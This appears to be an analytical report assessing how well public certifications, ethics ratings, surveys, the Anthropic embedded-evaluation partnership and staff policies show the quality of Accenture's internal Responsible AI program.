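| Standard | What it tests | Accenture's status | What it could establish about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | On BSI's list since 2013 | Whether the company protects the performance ratings that the tool uses |
| ISO 27701 | Management of personal data | Reported by Accenture | Whether the company handles employees' data under proper privacy rules |
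| CSA STAR | Security of cloud services | On BSI's list since 2017 | Whether the cloud platform is secure, if the tool runs on one that the certificate covers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | No public certificate found | Whether someone assessed the tool's effects on people and acted on the result |

A certificate applies only to the activities in its scope. BSI lists the scope of the security certificate as providing "Technology and Operations services and solutions", which sounds like client work, so it isn't clear that the certificate covers a staffing tool for Accenture's own use. The privacy certificate is more likely to cover such a tool, because Accenture describes it as covering both the enterprise and its client services.

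Certification to the ISO/IEC 42001 standard is the closest thing to an outside test of the Responsible AI program. To be certified, a company must show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, monitors its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor samples records and returns for regular checks. An auditor might ask to see the assessment of the ranking tool's effects and check whether anyone followed up on the finding about part-time staff. The standard doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap between part-time and full-time staff, so a certified company could still use an unfair tool. But the auditor would have seen some of the records that Accenture doesn't publish.

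Two of Accenture's competitors have this certificate. Cognizant announced its certificate in December 2024 and called itself the first global IT services company with an accredited one (AIwire, *Cognizant Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for AI Management Systems*, 2024). BCG announced its own in January 2026 and said it was among the first 100 organizations worldwide to get one (BCG, 2026).

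Accenture doesn't appear to have announced certification to the AI standard. The standard is missing from BSI's list of Accenture's certificates as of November 2025, but so is the privacy standard that Accenture says BSI certified, so the list is incomplete. Accenture could also hold a certificate from another body, or one for a single business unit. BSI already certifies Accenture to other standards, and ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that both the British and the Dutch authorities have accredited BSI to certify companies to the AI standard. To settle the question, a client can ask Accenture for the certificate, its scope and the name of the certifier.

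### Ethics and sustainability ratings

Ethisphere, a US company that sells ethics benchmarking and advice to businesses, has put Accenture on its list of the World's Most Ethical Companies for more than 15 years. To be considered, companies must apply, pay a fee, answer a long questionnaire about their governance, culture and compliance program, and send supporting documents. Ethisphere scores the applicants and publishes the names of the honorees, but not their scores or the names of unsuccessful applicants.

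The listing is some evidence that Accenture has a serious compliance department, which matters because the Responsible AI program is based on the Code of Business Ethics. But outsiders can learn little about Accenture's AI screening from it, because a company with strict bribery rules and a well-run helpline could make the list even if its AI screening were poor.

Accenture's sustainability rating is even less relevant to its AI compliance program. EcoVadis (2025) gave Accenture a Platinum Medal in June 2025, which goes to the top 1% of the companies it assessed over the previous year. EcoVadis warns on the certificate that a medal does not endorse the company or its products. Industry analysts also rank Accenture, but mostly as a seller of AI services. None of the well-known ratings appears to include a separate public score for how Accenture governs its own AI.

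### The 2% survey

In 2024, Accenture publicized a survey finding that only 2% of companies had fully put responsible AI into operation. That figure makes a company with any program at all look advanced, so the survey's method matters.

The 2% figure comes from companies rating themselves. An executive who wants to look good will say yes too easily, and one who has never seen a risk assessment might not know the answer. Both problems would make the true share lower than 2%. But "fully" is a demanding word, and a careful company with a good program might say no because one subsidiary hadn't finished its inventory. In a survey of 1,000 companies, 2% would be 20 companies, so a few generous answers could change the result noticeably.

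Accenture has not publicly placed itself in the 2%. It later reported that no company had reached the top level of responsible AI maturity, and it put itself at the third of four stages in *From compliance to confidence*. That rating is fairly modest, but Accenture assessed itself on a scale it designed.

Academic researchers can provide some outside scrutiny. Stanford researchers worked with Accenture on a 2024 survey of responsible AI at about 1,000 organizations, which appeared in the university's AI Index. They could improve the questions and the sampling, but they didn't inspect the companies' systems. Accenture also has a financial tie to the institute that publishes the index. Stanford HAI (2022) announced that Accenture had joined its corporate affiliate program and would support faculty research in the first year.

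Accenture also sells help to companies outside the 2%, so a low figure is much more useful to its sales staff than a high one would have been. The figure could still be right, and other surveys might well find something similar.

### A program that is also a sales argument

Julie Sweet has summed up the sales argument as "We do this for ourselves." The responsible AI platform that Accenture launched with Amazon in 2024 has five offerings for clients: governance, risk assessment, testing, monitoring, and effects on the wider enterprise. These match Chakraborty's five steps for the internal program, in the same order.

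There are good reasons to be reassured that Accenture sells the same method it uses internally. A consulting company caught ignoring its own method would lose clients, so Accenture has more to lose from a bad AI failure than a company that doesn't sell one. Using the method internally also shows its consultants which parts are unworkable. Big clients can ask awkward questions before they sign a contract, or demand to see records in private, so some may know far more about the program than the public does.

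The same incentive gives Accenture a reason to describe the program favorably and leave out the parts that went badly. The program could be good and the public account of it could still be too flattering.

Published results tend to cover speed and scale rather than accuracy. One example is Cyber.AI, a security product that Accenture built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Accenture runs it across its own IT systems, where it covers 1,600 applications and has cut the time for a security scan from 3–5 days to under an hour. The tip sheet doesn't give figures for how many real weaknesses the faster scan missed or how many false alarms it raised, which a buyer should also want to know.

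Accenture would make the program more credible by describing one AI use that it had wanted, tested and then refused, and explaining why. This would help more than another figure about speed, because a seller's account is more believable when it includes something slightly unfavorable to the seller.

### The Anthropic partnership

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to test its models from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work within an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Accenture's team will also attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards.

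Faculty, a specialist AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* describes AI safety as a central theme of the purchase and says Faculty already worked with AI labs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, hence the $2 billion in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

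The reaction was mostly about independence. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, even though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's reason is that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amazon described a joint effort with both companies in 2024, and in December 2025 Anthropic announced plans to design new AI products with Accenture and jointly invest in a center for that work.

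*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum published on the same day, calls for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate. Its more than 100 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter doesn't name Accenture and, given the date, was probably not a response to the deal. But on a plain reading, Accenture would fail this condition because it builds and sells products with Anthropic.

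*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk. Some signatories also work for METR and SecureBio, two other evaluators that Anthropic uses, so they have a stake in who counts as independent. That doesn't make their condition a bad one. Company auditors face limits on the other services they can sell to the same client for much the same reason.

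Under Anthropic's own requirements, set out a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. If Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion evenly over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue for fiscal 2026. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the fee, but the loss might badly hurt Faculty, which is much smaller. The bigger temptation to be lenient is probably the business Accenture does by building with Claude, which a harsh evaluation could put at risk.

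The deal is evidence that a sophisticated client trusts Accenture's people with sensitive work, but it isn't an audit of how Accenture governs its own AI. Anthropic said Accenture would contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI. It published no review of Accenture's screening, monitoring or refusals, though it may have checked these privately. Even so, testing a model takes different skills from governing a company's use of AI. A team could be excellent at getting a model to reveal dangerous information and have no say over whether Accenture's human resources department can use a staffing tool.

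Accenture's purchase of Faculty could still improve the program. When Accenture announced the deal, it said Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. In 2024, the chief technology officer sat on the program's steering committee. If that is still the case, someone with long experience in AI safety now helps oversee the internal rules, which would benefit the program more directly than the contract with Anthropic.

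### "Human by design" in practice

Under the first of its seven principles, Accenture should work out how AI affects people and manage those effects. Outsiders can compare that principle with how the company has treated its own staff.

In September 2025, Accenture told investors about a restructuring that it expected to cost $865 million over six months. Its workforce had fallen from about 791,000 to 779,000 in a single quarter. Chief executive Julie Sweet said the company would mainly retrain staff and would quickly let go of those it didn't think it could retrain. The workforce has since grown to about 814,000, so AI did not simply replace staff, though many of the new employees will be doing different jobs from the people who left.

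The job cuts are a weak test of the principle. The seven principles apply to AI systems, and managers can decide to cut jobs because demand for AI has changed without using an AI system to make that decision. The cuts would be a much stronger test if software had helped choose who left, but there is no public evidence that it did. They do show that the workforce effects of AI are a current concern at Accenture.

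The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a Financial Times report from February, draws on an internal email and people familiar with the matter. Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. It also began collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. Accenture replied that its strategy requires people to adopt the latest tools to serve clients well. Fortune (2026) names KPMG and Ring among other companies that connect AI use to employees' prospects or pay.

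According to The Decoder, two people familiar with the change complained that some of the tools were "broken slop generators", and one person said they would quit immediately if the rule applied to them. A few anonymous critics in a huge company don't show what staff in general think. The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. Employment law or worker-monitoring rules could explain the European exemption, but that's a guess.

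Accenture has a reasonable argument for pushing adoption. Senior people who never use AI will give poor advice about it and may be bad at noticing when a junior colleague's AI-written report is wrong. Encouraging the approved tools could also help the program, because people who are comfortable with them have less reason to paste client data into a public chatbot.

Log-ins are a poor measure of good use. Someone who opens the tool every Monday and then closes it looks the same as someone who uses it carefully all week. Someone who decides the tool is too unreliable for a particular client could look worse than both, even though a responsible AI program should want people to make that judgment. The policy also makes it riskier to complain. A senior manager hoping for promotion might hesitate to report that a tool keeps inventing figures if avoiding the tool counts against them.

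The log-in counter may never have gone through the program. It could be ordinary software that counts visits without using AI, even though its purpose is to change how people use AI. Accenture could answer the concern by publishing how it weighed the effects on staff, or by telling them that a well-reasoned decision not to use a tool won't hurt their chances.

### Incidents and risk factors

No AI incident, complaint or enforcement case involving Accenture's internal systems appears to be public. This is mildly reassuring because journalists and regulators watch Accenture as a large listed company, but failures of internal tools are hard to see from outside.

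In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report after an academic noticed references that didn't exist, and the company acknowledged that it had used AI in the work. Anyone could check those references because the government had published the report, but nobody outside Accenture could check a ranking of its employees. A part-timer who kept missing out on good projects might blame a manager or bad luck, and might not know that software had produced the ranking. If the employee did complain, the company could settle the matter privately.

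Under "risk factors" in its annual reports, Accenture warns investors that developing and using AI could damage its reputation or lead to legal or regulatory action. Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves against shareholders who might later claim they weren't told. By including this one, Accenture admits that its program can't remove the risk, but not that anything has gone wrong.

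The risk factors in Accenture's annual reports are worth rereading each year because they sometimes include real events. In 2021, when Accenture had held its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for eight years, attackers using the LockBit ransomware broke into one of its systems. The company disclosed in that year's annual report that a third party had extracted proprietary information and made some of it public.
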